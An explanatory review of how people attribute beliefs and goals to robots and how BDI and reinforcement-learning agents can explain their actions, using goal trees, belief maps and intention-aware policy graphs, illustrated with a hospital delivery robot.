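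| Reductionism | The sentence is true because of something that is not mental, such as an entry in the robot's map. |
| Fictionalism | The belief exists only in a story that people tell about the robot. |
| Eliminativism | The robot has no mental states. |
| Agnosticism | She has no belief either way. |

He treats instrumentalism separately because it involves a decision rather than a belief. An instrumentalist nurse chooses to suppose that the robot has beliefs because this helps her predict its behavior, much as someone may accept a premise for the sake of argument.

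Whether people can attribute mental states to something without believing it has them depends partly on what "attribute" means. Some of the women who described Heider and Simmel's cardboard triangles as people may not have believed that the triangles had mental states. Those women still attributed mental states to the triangles if describing them in mental terms is enough, but not if attribution requires belief. Under either definition, we cannot tell from the women's descriptions what they believed. The experiments with Ellis, the household robots and the parking offer have the same limitation, and are better evidence of how people talk about robots than of what they believe about them.

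People who work with AI do not agree on how to describe it either. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023 for *Method, Mind, and Morality*. One described an AI system as an "early proto-entity", and another dismissed the idea of an AI coworker as "more a marketing ploy". A researcher at a leading AI lab compared such systems to a cacophony of ten million personalities and doubted that they had any overarching goal. Explaining a language model's behavior by its goals assumes a single agent that has those goals, so this doubt is a problem for such explanations.

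### Does it help people predict the robot?

Dennett recommended the intentional stance mainly as a way to predict behavior, which people who live with robots have to do all the time. Datteri (2026) gives the example of someone who remembers leaving a bin in front of a robot's docking station and moves it so that the robot can recharge. A pedestrian deciding whether to cross in front of an autonomous car likewise has to predict whether it will stop.

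Thellman and Ziemke wrote in 2019 that the predictive value of the intentional stance toward robots was "largely unassessed". Researchers had asked people to describe, explain and rate what robots did, but had rarely asked them to predict what a robot would do next. One exception was work by Sciutti and colleagues, who found that people watching a robot's movement look toward its goal before the movement is finished. But people can anticipate where a movement is heading without considering what the robot believes.

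The stance is probably more useful for some machines than for others. Thellman and Ziemke place a thermostat at one extreme. Someone can predict that it will turn on the heating because it "wants" the room at 73 degrees and "knows" that the temperature has fallen, but they could predict this just as well without those words. Dennett's chess computer is at the other extreme, since an opponent can hardly predict its moves without attributing beliefs and desires to it. Robots could fall anywhere between the two.

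Thellman and Ziemke propose using the false-belief task to study whether people consider a robot's beliefs when predicting its behavior. Psychologists developed the task to test whether children understand that others can be wrong. A participant sees a robot register where an object is. Someone then moves the object while the robot is not observing, and the participant predicts where the robot will look for it. The robot's belief must be false because, if it were accurate, a participant who considered only the object's real location would also predict correctly.

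The hospital could run a similar test. Suppose the robot registers the linen cart in the corridor and goes down to the pharmacy, and a porter then moves the cart. A nurse who thinks only about the corridor will expect the robot to return by the usual route, while one who thinks about what the robot takes to be true will expect another detour. The second nurse will be right if the robot's map still marks the corridor as blocked.

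But she could also be wrong for a reason that would not arise with a porter. The hospital's cameras might have sent the robot a new map while it was in the pharmacy, or its software might delete obstacles after five minutes. Thellman and de Graaf describe a related "perceptual belief problem", in which people may struggle to understand what a robot has detected because it perceives the world differently from them. For example, a nurse may assume the robot can see a glass door, although laser scanners often fail to detect glass. To predict the robot from its beliefs, she first has to know something about its sensors and memory, which means taking the design stance for a while.

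A satisfying explanation also doesn't necessarily help people predict what a system will do. Gyevnar and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Celar and Byrne with a program that judged whether drivers were over the legal alcohol limit. Counterfactual explanations, such as that a driver would have been under the limit after three drinks, made people better at predicting the program's decisions than explanations that only named the cause. In the driving experiment, however, raters liked answers to the counterfactual prompt least. Cars in traffic are much harder to predict than a rule about alcohol, so counterfactual explanations may not have the same advantage there. The raters didn't have to predict what the blue car would do, so their ratings can't show whether such explanations would have helped.

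Researchers also disagree about whether believing that a robot's mental states are real affects how people predict its behavior. Thellman and Ziemke knew of no evidence that it does, and thought it seemed not to. Datteri replies that a lack of evidence is a good reason to look for some. In simple cases, Thellman and Ziemke are probably right. A nurse who thinks the robot really believes the corridor is blocked and a nurse who treats this as a figure of speech will both expect a detour. But the first nurse might also expect the robot to remember who left the cart there, or to resent it, and nothing in the robot's map would support either prediction.

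## How can an AI agent explain itself by its beliefs and goals?

A nurse can't know that a delivery robot won't resent the person who left a cart in the corridor unless someone tells her how the robot works, and the robot could do this itself. *How People Explain Action (and Autonomous Intelligent Systems Should Too)* (de Graaf and Malle, 2017) proposes that machines explain their intentional actions as people do, by giving reasons.

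De Graaf and Malle start from the premise that people treat autonomous systems as intentional agents, and so apply to them the framework they use for human behavior. They argue that people will expect and understand explanations in that framework, and that designers should therefore build systems that provide them.

The experiments with Ellis in the kitchen and with household robots support the premises about what people do, at least as claims about how people talk. The claim that such explanations help people understand AI agents is mostly an inference from those premises. Thellman and de Graaf, who restate the proposal, write that "it stands to reason" that people will be comfortable with robots that explain themselves this way.

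The argument also ignores what happens inside the robot. If a programmer has attached the sentence "I thought the corridor was blocked" to every late delivery, a nurse can understand it and still learn nothing about the robot. For her to learn about the robot, it must contain something that corresponds to the belief and that affected its route.

### Seven practical obstacles

Even if a robot had suitable beliefs and goals, it would be hard to make it explain them well. Thellman and de Graaf list seven open problems, illustrated here with the delivery robot.

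| Problem | On the ward |
|---|---|
| Perceptual beliefs | The robot registers an obstacle at a map coordinate, but the nurse needs to hear "the linen cart outside room 12". |
| Language | The technician can work with route costs, but the nurse expects words like "thought" and "wanted". |
| Classes of behavior | The robot should give a reason for avoiding a cart and a cause for a slipping wheel, so it has to tell an action from an accident. |
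| Selection | The robot tracked hundreds of facts on its trip, and the nurse wants the one or two that matter. |
| Timing | The nurse may welcome an explanation before the detour but not in the middle of an emergency. |
| Content | A detour could serve many goals, and the robot has to identify the one that led to this detour. |
| Common ground | A porter would realize that the nurse already knows about the cart, but the robot may not. |

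A BDI agent's program records which goal led to which action, and its entries resemble the words a nurse would use. This gives the agent an advantage in choosing what to explain, but no special advantage in choosing when to explain it or in working out what the nurse already knows.

Dennis and Oren (2021), in *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue*, offer a partial solution to the problem of common ground. In their system, a person and an agent reveal their versions of what happened to each other bit by bit, until they find a difference or conclude that they agree. The nurse might say that the corridor was clear at two o'clock, and the robot might reply that its scanner detected an object at ten past. They would then know to ask about those ten minutes.

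### Tracing the detour to a belief and a goal

A BDI agent chooses its actions based on its stored beliefs and goals, so a program can explain an action by tracing it back to the beliefs and goals that led to it. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) describes the usual method, in which the agent logs its beliefs, goals and actions, and an algorithm selects the relevant entries when someone asks for an explanation.

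Harbers, Broekens and colleagues (2010), in *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models*, arrange an agent's goals in a tree. The main goal branches into subgoals, and these branch into actions. A branch can carry a condition, which is something the agent must believe before it takes that branch. A small tree for the delivery robot might look like this:

- Deliver the medication (do all of these in order)
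  - Collect the medication from the pharmacy
  - Reach the ward (do one of these)
    - Take the usual corridor, if it is clear
    - Take the long route, if the usual corridor is blocked
    - Wait and then take the usual corridor, if it is blocked
  - Hand the medication to a nurse

Suppose the robot takes the long route at 2:10 and the nurse asks why at 2:30. The explanation program finds the action in the log and locates it in the tree. The goal directly above it is to reach the ward. The condition on the action's branch is that the usual corridor is blocked, and the program checks the log to confirm that this belief was in the robot's belief store at 2:10. It then fills in a sentence with the belief, the goal or both.

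| Type of explanation | "Why did you take the long route?" |
|---|---|
| Belief | "I thought the usual corridor was blocked." |
| Goal | "I wanted to reach the ward." |
| Combined | "I wanted to reach the ward, and I thought the usual corridor was blocked." |

The program needs the log because the robot's beliefs change. If a porter moved the cart at 2:20, the robot may now believe the corridor is clear, and its current beliefs would make the detour look senseless.

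The goal explanation does not help much here, since the nurse could have guessed that the robot wanted to reach the ward. Harbers and colleagues noticed this problem with actions that are one of several ways to achieve a goal. For example, someone who asks why a person cycled to the shop does not want to hear that the person wanted to go to the shop. For such actions, Harbers and colleagues recommend giving the belief together with the goal one level higher, which for the robot is to deliver the medication.

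### How accurate are these explanations?

The explanations are accurate because they mention the entries that control the robot. If an engineer changed "blocked" to "clear" in the belief store, the robot would take the usual corridor. The belief explanation is accurate even if the scanner misclassified a shadow as a cart, because it describes what the robot registered. A nurse who hears it and finds an empty corridor has good reason to suspect the scanner.

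The explanation still depends a lot on how the designers drew the tree. Harbers and colleagues point out that two trees can produce the same behavior but different explanations. For example, a firefighter in a training simulation has to go to the head officer and report new information. A designer can make these two neighboring steps, or make reporting the goal and going to the officer a step toward it. The firefighter does the same things either way, but only the second tree has reporting as the goal directly above going to the officer.

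The label given to a goal also affects how people understand the explanation. The hospital's engineers could rename the robot's main goal "care for the patients" without changing any of its routes, and the robot would then explain its deliveries by its wish to care for the patients. The explanation would still identify the correct part of the program, but the nurse would overestimate what that part does.

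Harbers and colleagues also suggest giving agents some background beliefs that they always hold. These never affect what the agent does, but they make its explanations more informative. The delivery robot might always believe that late medication is dangerous and mention this after every detour. This could be helpful, but it gives up the main advantage of the method, since the belief never affected which route the robot took.

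The explanation also doesn't cover where the belief came from. If a trained network recognized the cart, the belief store contains only the network's output. The robot can accurately report that it believed the corridor was blocked, but the tree doesn't record why the network produced that output.

### Explaining a choice by preferences

The combined explanation is incomplete because it would explain waiting equally well. Waiting would also get the robot to the ward, and it depends on the same condition. A nurse who asks "Why didn't you just wait?" needs to know why the robot preferred what it did to waiting.

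*Why Bad Coffee?* (Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, 2022) adds this information as valuings, the third type of reason in Malle's scheme. In its example, Jo, an academic, is visiting another university and needs coffee. The kitchen has bad coffee that is free with a staff card, Jo's colleague Ann has good free coffee in her office, and a shop a few buildings away sells very good coffee. The designer labels each option with its quality, cost and distance, and ranks these attributes by their importance to Jo.

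To explain Jo's choice, their program collects the condition that made the chosen option possible, the conditions that ruled out other options, and Jo's preference for the chosen option over each of the other possible options. If Jo goes to the shop, the explanation is that he had money, that Ann was not in her office, and that he prefers the shop's coffee to the kitchen's in this situation. The program can also report a failed attempt (he went to Ann's office first, but she had left) or a preparatory step (he went to the kitchen to get coffee there).

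The same method works for the robot if its designers label the three ways to reach the ward and rank punctuality above distance.

| Option | Possible at 2:10? | Arrival | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual corridor | No | On time | Short |
| Long route | Yes | On time | Long |
| Wait, then usual corridor | Yes | Late | Short |

The robot can now answer the nurse, "I preferred the long route to waiting because it got me here on time, and that matters more than distance." It can also explain why it accepted a drawback, such as the extra distance. It could not give either explanation using only its beliefs and goals.

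Unlike a person's valuing, the robot's preference is only a ranking in its settings, and the program doesn't have to contain anything like enjoyment. The ranking also doesn't include the reason punctuality comes first. If the nurse asks for that reason, the answer is that the hospital wanted it that way, which is a causal history of the robot's reasons.

Full explanations of this type can be long. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, shortens them by answering questions like "Why did you do this instead of that?" The method omits any goal that both actions would have served and any condition that only earlier actions needed. Suppose an agent uses its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. A full explanation of why it fetched its card has six parts, including that Ann was out and that the agent preferred the kitchen to the shop. An explanation of why it fetched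 its own card instead of a colleague's has only two parts, that it had a card and that it preferred using its own. In tests on 1,000 random trees, as the full explanations grew beyond ten parts, the contrastive ones stayed about the same length. Davies and Esfandiari (2026), in *Ex-Plan*, use agents' plans and a record of what they did to answer similar questions about agents written in AgentSpeak, a BDI programming language.

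The robot can't answer some questions this way. If the nurse asks why it didn't take the elevator, and its designers never put an elevator in the tree, the robot has no belief, goal or preference to cite. *Self-Explaining Cognitive Agents*, a page by the developers of the agent language GOAL, notes that answers to "why not" questions may require knowledge of the design that the agent doesn't have. The robot would have the same difficulty explaining why it woke the napping patients, because its designers gave noise no weight.

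In *Explaining Robot Behaviour*, Kaptein (2020) argues that robots must also be able to use emotion words. The delivery robot could say that it was worried about being late, and a nurse might find this natural. But nothing in the robot's tree corresponds to worry, so the sentence would be less accurate than the other explanations unless the designers added a state that worked like worry and affected the route.

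### Do people prefer beliefs or goals?

Harbers and colleagues compared three studies of explanations from goal trees. In the first, eight navy instructors chose the explanations of firefighters' actions that they thought would best help trainees. In the second, 20 people with no firefighting experience chose the explanations that best helped them understand a leading firefighter's task. In the third, 30 people who knew how to make pancakes rated explanations of a virtual cook's actions from 1 to 5.

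Across all the actions, the instructors chose a goal about 75 percent of the time on average, while the novices chose a belief about 64 percent. When the action was one of several options, like the robot's detour, the novices chose the belief 85 percent of the time. The people who could make pancakes rated the goal directly above an action at about 3.0 on average and the belief at about 2.6.

Harbers and colleagues suggest that novices prefer beliefs because beliefs are harder to guess from the context, while people who know a task may focus on it as a whole or forget what a beginner can't infer. This is plausible, but the studies also differed in their tasks, actions and method of questioning. In the pancake study, only ten people rated each type of explanation. The resulting guideline, to give the belief and the goal together, is sensible given this uncertainty.

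In *Personalised Self-Explanation by Robots*, Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues (2017) compared the choices of 19 children with diabetes and 19 parents, who were asked about a small humanoid robot that helps children manage the illness. For each of nine actions, participants chose between an explanation that gave the robot's belief and one that gave its goal. For example, when the robot told a boy with low blood sugar to take dextrose, the belief was that he didn't yet know how to correct it, and the goal was to teach him to cope.

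Both groups preferred goals. The median adult chose the goal for seven of the nine actions (78 percent) and the median child for six (67 percent), a statistically significant difference of moderate size (r = 0.33, p = 0.04). On this evidence alone, designers would have little reason to build separate explanations for children. The preference for goals fits the idea about familiarity, since these families dealt with diabetes every day.

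In the largest of these studies, *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition in the Usefulness of Robot Explanations* (Kopecka, Such and Luck, 2024), 468 people in the UK were shown 28 actions by a household robot, such as preparing a meal, each with one explanation. Seven explanations gave a belief ("It was close to a usual mealtime"), seven gave a goal, seven gave both, and seven only restated the action. Participants rated how useful each explanation was for understanding the action on a scale from 1 to 7, so the total for each type could range from 7 to 49.

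| Explanation | Median total | Per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Belief and goal | 42 | 6.0 |
| Belief | 38 | 5.4 |
| Goal | 36 | 5.1 |
| Restated action | 20 | 2.9 |

64 percent of participants rated combined explanations highest or tied for highest. Beliefs rated significantly higher than goals only after each person's rating of the restated actions was subtracted. Adding goals to beliefs, or beliefs to goals, raised ratings by less than a point on the seven-point scale, while giving any reason at all raised them by more than two.

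None of these studies offered participants an explanation that included a valuing, but Winikoff and colleagues did when they asked 109 people to rank five explanations of a choice of coffee. People preferred explanations that compared the options ("better than the kitchen and cheaper than in the shop") or combined a valuing with beliefs. They ranked both above an explanation that combined a goal with a belief, which is the combination Harbers and colleagues recommend.

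*Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023) found a similar pattern with an imaginary phone assistant that unexpectedly buys its user a bus ticket. Including a valuing in an explanation multiplied the odds that people would prefer it by about 11. Including beliefs multiplied the odds by 2.3 and including desires by 1.7, while including a preparatory step cut them by 69 percent.

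The figure for valuings is hard to generalize because it comes from five explanations of a single event. That event was a surprising choice between known options, where a preference is most informative. The valuing also included the assistant's belief that a short trip was the most important factor "for you". Participants may have liked being told that the assistant had considered their wishes, which a ranking of routes by distance would not convey.

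### Rated usefulness and actual understanding

All these studies measured what people preferred or found useful. Kopecka and colleagues also asked participants whether they understood the explanations, but did not test their understanding. People with a more positive attitude toward the robot gave higher ratings to every type of explanation, even restated actions, which contained no information beyond the action itself. The ratings therefore evidently reflected, in part, goodwill toward the robot.

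In a 2026 experiment, Winikoff tested whether explanations had other benefits. 104 people read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone in six scenarios, and received full explanations, contrastive ones or none. Their median trust in the two systems, on a five-point scale, was as follows.

| Explanation | Pancake robot | Rescue drone |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| None | 3.33 | 3.5 |
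| Full | 3.0 | 3.17 |

Contrastive and full explanations differed significantly from each other in the statistical tests, but neither differed significantly from no explanation. In two scenarios, people who got full explanations were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who got none. Winikoff suspects that the explanations were too long or complex. The details may instead have given people something to disagree with. That would not always be bad, since a nurse who learns that a robot ranks punctuality above everything else may be right to trust it less.

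People's preferences were also a poor guide to these effects. When asked to choose, participants favored the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the rest. In one scenario where they favored the full explanation, the contrastive one compared flipping a pancake with a spatula to tossing it in the air, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip, which may have been what people wanted to know.

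Explanations can also have unwelcome effects on behavior. Kaptein reports that children may follow a robot's suggestions more often when it gives no explanation. Whether this is a drawback of explaining depends on whether the suggestions were good and whether the children had reasons to refuse them.

Measuring understanding would require questions with right and wrong answers. For example, researchers could tell one group of nurses only that the delivery robot thought the corridor was blocked, and tell a second group that it also preferred arriving on time to a short trip. They could then ask both groups what the robot would do at the same blocked corridor if it were carrying clean linen that nobody needed until evening. The robot would wait, because that would shorten the trip without making the delivery late. Nurses who knew its preference could work this out, while the others would have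 good reason to expect another detour.

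## How can goals be identified in a reinforcement-learning agent?

A BDI robot can explain its detour because its designers wrote its goals into a tree, but a reinforcement-learning robot has no such tree. Its developers choose a reward, and a learning algorithm turns the robot's experience into a policy that doesn't specify what the actions are for. The reward alone isn't enough to identify the goal either. The CoinRun agent that Ward and colleagues discuss was rewarded for getting the coin but learned to run to the right.

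### States, actions, rewards and Q-values

A state is the agent's situation at one moment, such as the robot's position and whether its scanner detects an obstacle. In each state the agent takes an action, such as turning left. It then receives a reward, which may be zero or negative, and enters a new state.

Many agents learn a Q-value for each combination of state and action. Q(s,a) estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and picks the best-looking actions from then on. Later rewards may count for less, in which case each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, the agent keeps these values in a table and adjusts one entry after each step:

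Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [r + γ · max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here *r* is the reward the agent just received, *s′* is its new state, and max Q(s′,a′) is the highest value of any action available in that state. The term in brackets is the difference between the new estimate and the old one, and the learning rate α sets how far the agent moves its old estimate toward the new one. Once trained, the agent picks the action with the highest value.

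Suppose turning left at the blocked corridor has a value of 30 and waiting has a value of −40. The robot turns left because its value is higher, but that value is a total, and we can't tell from the total alone what went into it.

### Two routes with the same value

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) prove this observation in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* with a small example that can be set in the hospital. A robot leaves the pharmacy with a package that either of two wings could use. It can turn east or west, and neither turn earns a reward. In either wing, it earns 2 for handing the package to a nurse or 1 for leaving it in a locker, and then the trip ends. Rewards are not discounted.

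After enough practice, turning east and turning west both have a value of 2. Someone who knows only that the robot's best option at the pharmacy has a value of 2 can't tell which nurse the robot expects to meet. Yau and colleagues conclude that nobody can reliably recover an agent's intended outcome from its values after training, and that developers have to collect that information while the agent learns.

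The proof supports a narrower claim than the abstract's claim that general methods of this kind are impossible. Someone who has the whole table and knows that turning east leads to the east wing can look up the best action there and work out the rest of the trip. In this example, the ambiguity disappears as soon as the robot turns.

However, simulating the trip shows what the robot will do in the hospital as it is now, which may differ from what it learned to expect. Suppose a nurse was always at the east desk during training, but the desk is empty at night. A simulation of the night shift would show the robot standing at an empty desk, but not that it learned to value turning east because doing so led to meeting a nurse. Yau and colleagues list other sources of mismatch, including chance events and biases in the learning method.

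### Belief maps

Their solution is to keep a second table during training, which they call a belief map. For each state and action, H(s,a) records how many times the agent can expect to visit every other combination of state and action afterwards, with later visits discounted like later rewards. The update copies the one for Q-values:

H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α [1(s,a) + γ · H(s′,a\*) − H(s,a)]

The term 1(s,a) is a table with a 1 at the current state and action and 0 everywhere else, and *a\** is the action with the highest Q-value in the new state. The only real change is that the algorithm adds a visit instead of a reward.

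A belief map is consistent with the Q-values if

vec(H(s,a)) · vec(R) = Q(s,a)

for every state and action. R is a table of the reward for each state and action, and "vec" means writing a table out as one long list. To check the condition, one multiplies each expected number of visits by the reward for that visit and adds up the results. For the trained robot at the pharmacy, the sums are as follows.

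| State and action | Reward | Expected visits after turning east | Expected visits after turning west |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy: turn east | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pharmacy: turn west | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| East wing: hand to nurse | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| East wing: leave in locker | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| West wing: hand to nurse | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| West wing: leave in locker | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Visits × rewards, added up | | 2 | 2 |

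Both sums equal the Q-value of 2, but the columns differ, so the map preserves what the Q-values lost.

The condition also holds partway through training. If α is 0.5 and the robot has made two trips to the nurse in the east wing, its value for turning east is only 0.5. The map then gives 0.25 expected visits to that nurse, which multiplied by the reward of 2 is also 0.5. Yau and colleagues prove by induction that the condition always holds. It is trivially true at the start, when both tables are zero, and each update changes both tables in a way that keeps it true.

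One test of the method used a simplified game of blackjack, in which a player draws cards ("hits") to get close to 21 without going over, or stops ("sticks"). The agent trained on 500,000 games. When it held 10 against a dealer's 7, the map for hitting showed that it expected to keep drawing until it had a high total. The map had a peak at 20 because so many cards count as ten.

Yau and colleagues also compared two agents holding 7 against a dealer's 5, one well trained and the other trained on a small, fixed set of recorded games. The poorly trained agent tended to stick too early. According to its belief map, it expected to go over 21 more often after a hit than the well-trained agent did. This could help a developer, because the Q-values alone would have shown only that the agent undervalued hitting, not which bad outcome it considered too likely.

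The guarantee does not hold for deep networks, which most modern agents use instead of tables. Developers start a network with random weights, so its initial Q-values and belief map are unrelated, and the proof has no valid starting point. Starting both at zero would not be enough, because adjusting a network for one state also changes its output for others, and two networks won't change in the same way. Yau and colleagues found the approximate maps informative in their experiments, but warn that the method could attribute the wrong intention to an agent that uses a deep network.

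The size of the belief maps is also a problem. Their taxi game has 500 states and six actions, and a full set of maps for these 3,000 state-action pairs has nine million entries. For larger tasks, they suggest recording expected visits to concepts that people understand, such as a pinned knight in chess, instead of individual states.

A belief map also includes outcomes the agent isn't trying to achieve. If the delivery robot's detour passes the room where patients nap, the map will show that the robot expects to pass that room. Looking at each product of visits and reward before adding them up only partly separates goals from side effects. Arriving on time contributes a lot to the value of the detour and passing the nap room contributes nothing, but necessary steps such as entering the east wing contribute nothing either.

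### Splitting the reward or modeling causes

Developers who know the reward can also split it by type. Yau and colleagues describe this method, reward decomposition, which Juozapaitis and colleagues published in 2019. The agent learns a separate value for each type of reward. In the earlier blocked-corridor example, the detour's value of 30 would be split into 100 for punctuality and −70 for distance, and the value of −40 for waiting into 0 for punctuality and −40 for distance. The developers could then explain that the robot accepted losing 30 more points for distance to gain 100 for punctuality.

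This resembles Winikoff's explanations by valuings, except that the preference comes from learned values rather than a ranking. It explains why the agent preferred one action but not which events it expected, whereas a belief map does the reverse. Yau and colleagues point out that developers could use both.

Madumal and colleagues (2020) use a causal graph that shows how actions affect features of the environment and, through them, the reward. An explanation follows a path through the graph. For example, the robot took the long route to reach the ward sooner, which earns reward. The explanation depends on someone having drawn the graph's arrows correctly. *TalkToAgent* (2025) groups this work with counterfactual methods.

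Gyevnar and colleagues explain a self-driving car's actions by simulating other ways the traffic might have developed and looking for the factors that most affect what the car does. Their explanations can therefore cite another driver's behavior as a cause. But Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) note in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* that this method requires knowledge of the car's design, such as its reward function. A hospital that buys a robot may not have access to this kind of information.

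### Inferring intentions from observed behavior

*Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that needs only recordings of what an agent did. An observer first chooses a few features to describe each moment, such as a robot's location and whether it is carrying medication. Moments with the same feature values count as one state. A program then counts how often the agent took each action in each state, and how often each action led to each new state. The result is a policy graph, a network of states connected by actions and their probabilities.

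The observer also supplies a list of desires that the agent might have. Each desire *d* consists of a set of states and an action to perform there, such as handing over medication at the ward. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) defines the intention I_d(s) as the probability that an agent starting from state *s* will reach one of the desired states and perform the action there. To compute it, the program finds every path to a desired state, multiplies the probabilities along each path by the probability of the desired action at the end, and adds up the results.

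Suppose a graph has three states: a junction, a ward and a charging dock. A robot at the junction can head for the ward or the dock. If something blocks its way to the ward, it ends up at the dock. Reaching the dock ends the trip. The table compares two robots that behave differently.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads for the ward from the junction | 100% | 60% |
| Gets through when it heads for the ward | 60% | 100% |
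| Hands over the medication at the ward | 90% | 90% |
| Intention to deliver, at the junction | 1.0 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.6 × 1.0 × 0.9 = 0.54 |
| Potential intention, at the junction | 1.0 × 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.60 | 1.0 × 1.0 × 1.0 = 1.00 |

The robots have the same intention value, but Robot A always tries to reach the ward and often can't, whereas Robot B often doesn't try even though it always could. In work still in progress, Montese distinguishes such cases by introducing potential intention, the highest intention value the agent could have if it chose every action in favor of the desire. Robot A achieves 90 percent of its potential and Robot B only 54 percent, so the problem is the corridor in Robot A's case and the robot's own behavior in Robot B's.

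This separates what the robot chooses from what its surroundings allow, but it doesn't fully separate motivation from ability. Robot B might be as keen to deliver as Robot A but head for the dock because a faulty sensor wrongly reports a low battery. Its score would then look like a lack of motivation. Dennett's man under the tree raises the same difficulty, since an observer can infer a desire only by assuming something about belief.

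### Answering questions with a policy graph

The observer sets a commitment threshold to decide when an intention value is high enough to mention. Both robots at the junction count as intending to deliver the medication at a threshold of 0.5, but neither does at 0.6. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025) use the graph to answer three questions in *Policy Graphs and Intention*. The program says what the agent intends by listing the desires whose intention values are above the threshold. It says how the agent will fulfill one of these desires by finding a promising path through the graph. It says why the agent took an action by looking for a desire whose intention value the action tends to increase.

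Robot B's intention to deliver rises from 0.54 to 0.90 when it heads for the ward. For Robot A, the expected increase is zero, because its value at the junction is already calculated on the assumption that it will head there. Oddly, the program therefore has to answer "why" by describing Robot A's action as a gamble with a 60 percent chance of improving its position, even though Robot A is more committed than Robot B.

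Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested the method on Overcooked, a video game in which two agents make and serve onion soup. In one state, an agent was holding a dish in front of a pot of finished soup. Its intention to serve the soup was 0.505, barely above the 0.5 threshold for attributing an intention. The value was low because the agent often left the serving to its partner, which was standing near the dishes. With a slightly higher threshold, an observer would have concluded that the agent did not intend to serve the soup.

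Two measures of how well a list of desires fits an agent are how much of the time the agent has at least one intention above the threshold and how often it fulfills its intentions. In one kitchen, a trained agent had an intention 77 percent of the time, and its expected rate of fulfillment was 91 percent. A high rate of fulfillment alone is not evidence of purpose. An agent that chose its actions at random also scored well on fulfillment, because it was sometimes in a position where even random moves would eventually complete the task. It was rarely in such a position, so it scored low on the first measure.

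Montese and colleagues applied the method to 830 recorded city driving scenes of about twenty seconds each. They could attribute an intention to the car 75.7 percent of the time, and the car had a 92.0 percent chance of fulfilling it. Much of this came from the desire to keep in lane, which a car driving straight ahead in its lane fulfills by accelerating, braking or carrying on. The intention to let a pedestrian cross at a crosswalk was present only 1.0 percent of the time, and the car fulfilled it 83.6 percent of the time.

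The explanations depend heavily on which desires are listed. In one scene, another vehicle cut in without signaling, and the car braked. When the researchers asked why, the program's explanation was that braking furthered a lane change to the left, with a 20 percent chance of increasing that intention by 0.008. The list did not include emergency braking or avoiding obstacles, so the program picked the best of the remaining explanations, which was almost certainly wrong.

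The names of the desires can also mislead. The car had an "ignore stop sign" intention 3.2 percent of the time. The definition requires only that the car be moving near a stop sign without braking or stopping, and that it have no traffic light to obey. A driver who never saw the sign would also meet this definition, so the intention doesn't necessarily indicate recklessness.

Even with a complete list, the graph would not explain why avoiding a collision took priority over changing lanes. Montese places such questions on a "ladder of intentions", in which each rung causes the one below. From bottom to top, the rungs are the action, the policy or plan that produced it, the desires the policy serves, the agent's priorities among those desires, and the intentions of the agent's designer. An explanation can start at any rung and move up. On Malle's account, though, the designer's intentions would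 usually belong to the causal history of the agent's reasons.

### Can people identify the goal?

None of these publications on policy graphs tests whether the explanations help people. The closest evidence is in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, where Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested four other explanation methods. They trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, rewarding each for one of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. They then showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which goal each agent had. Random guessing would be correct 25 percent of the time.

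| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of its rewards over the next 40 time steps | 34.9% |
| Description of its next action in words | 28.7% |
| Image highlighting what most influenced its next action | 22.5% |

The two methods that covered the future did best, which gives some support to explaining agents by expected outcomes. But the reward forecast helped with only one goal. About half the time, people recognized the agent that was trying to lose a life, because it was the only one expecting negative rewards. They did little better than chance on the others. The most successful explanation, a video, mostly let people watch the agent and draw their own conclusions.

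People also seemed to expect sensible goals. When they saw only a description of the next action, they chose "survive" 144 times out of 400 and "lose a life" 86 times, although both were correct equally often. With these descriptions, their more confident answers were less accurate. How well people thought they understood an explanation did not correlate with how often they were right, so usefulness ratings in studies of BDI agents may also be a poor guide to understanding.

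### What justifies the words "belief" and "intention"?

Dennett argues that an observer may attribute a goal to an agent if doing so helps explain its behavior. *Introducing Project Telos*, a forum post about detecting goals in AI systems, calls this approach radical interpretation and traces it to the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis. The post connects it to inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a reward that would explain the observed behavior.

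Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues argue similarly. They concede that some agents may have no explicit intentions, but defend attributing intentions to them because it is useful. They also acknowledge that the desires are the observer's hypotheses. They think a program that searched for desires might find meaningless patterns, and that people would not understand why an agent wanted such things.

The graph can show that a hypothesis is wrong or incomplete. In one Overcooked game, an agent showed no intention for about 80 time steps. The researchers investigated and found that both pots were full of soup and that the agent's partner was passing it onions when it needed a plate. This is an advantage over casual interpretation, in which an observer can always invent a story afterwards.

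The graph is much less useful for choosing between hypotheses that both fit the agent's behavior. Suppose someone adds "drive past the nap room while patients are asleep" to the delivery robot's list of desires. If the robot always takes the detour after lunch, its calculated intention to do this will be close to 1. But the robot doesn't intend this under Ward and colleagues' definition or Duff's. I_d(s) is a forecast of what the agent will do, and an agent reliably brings about many things that it isn't trying to achieve.

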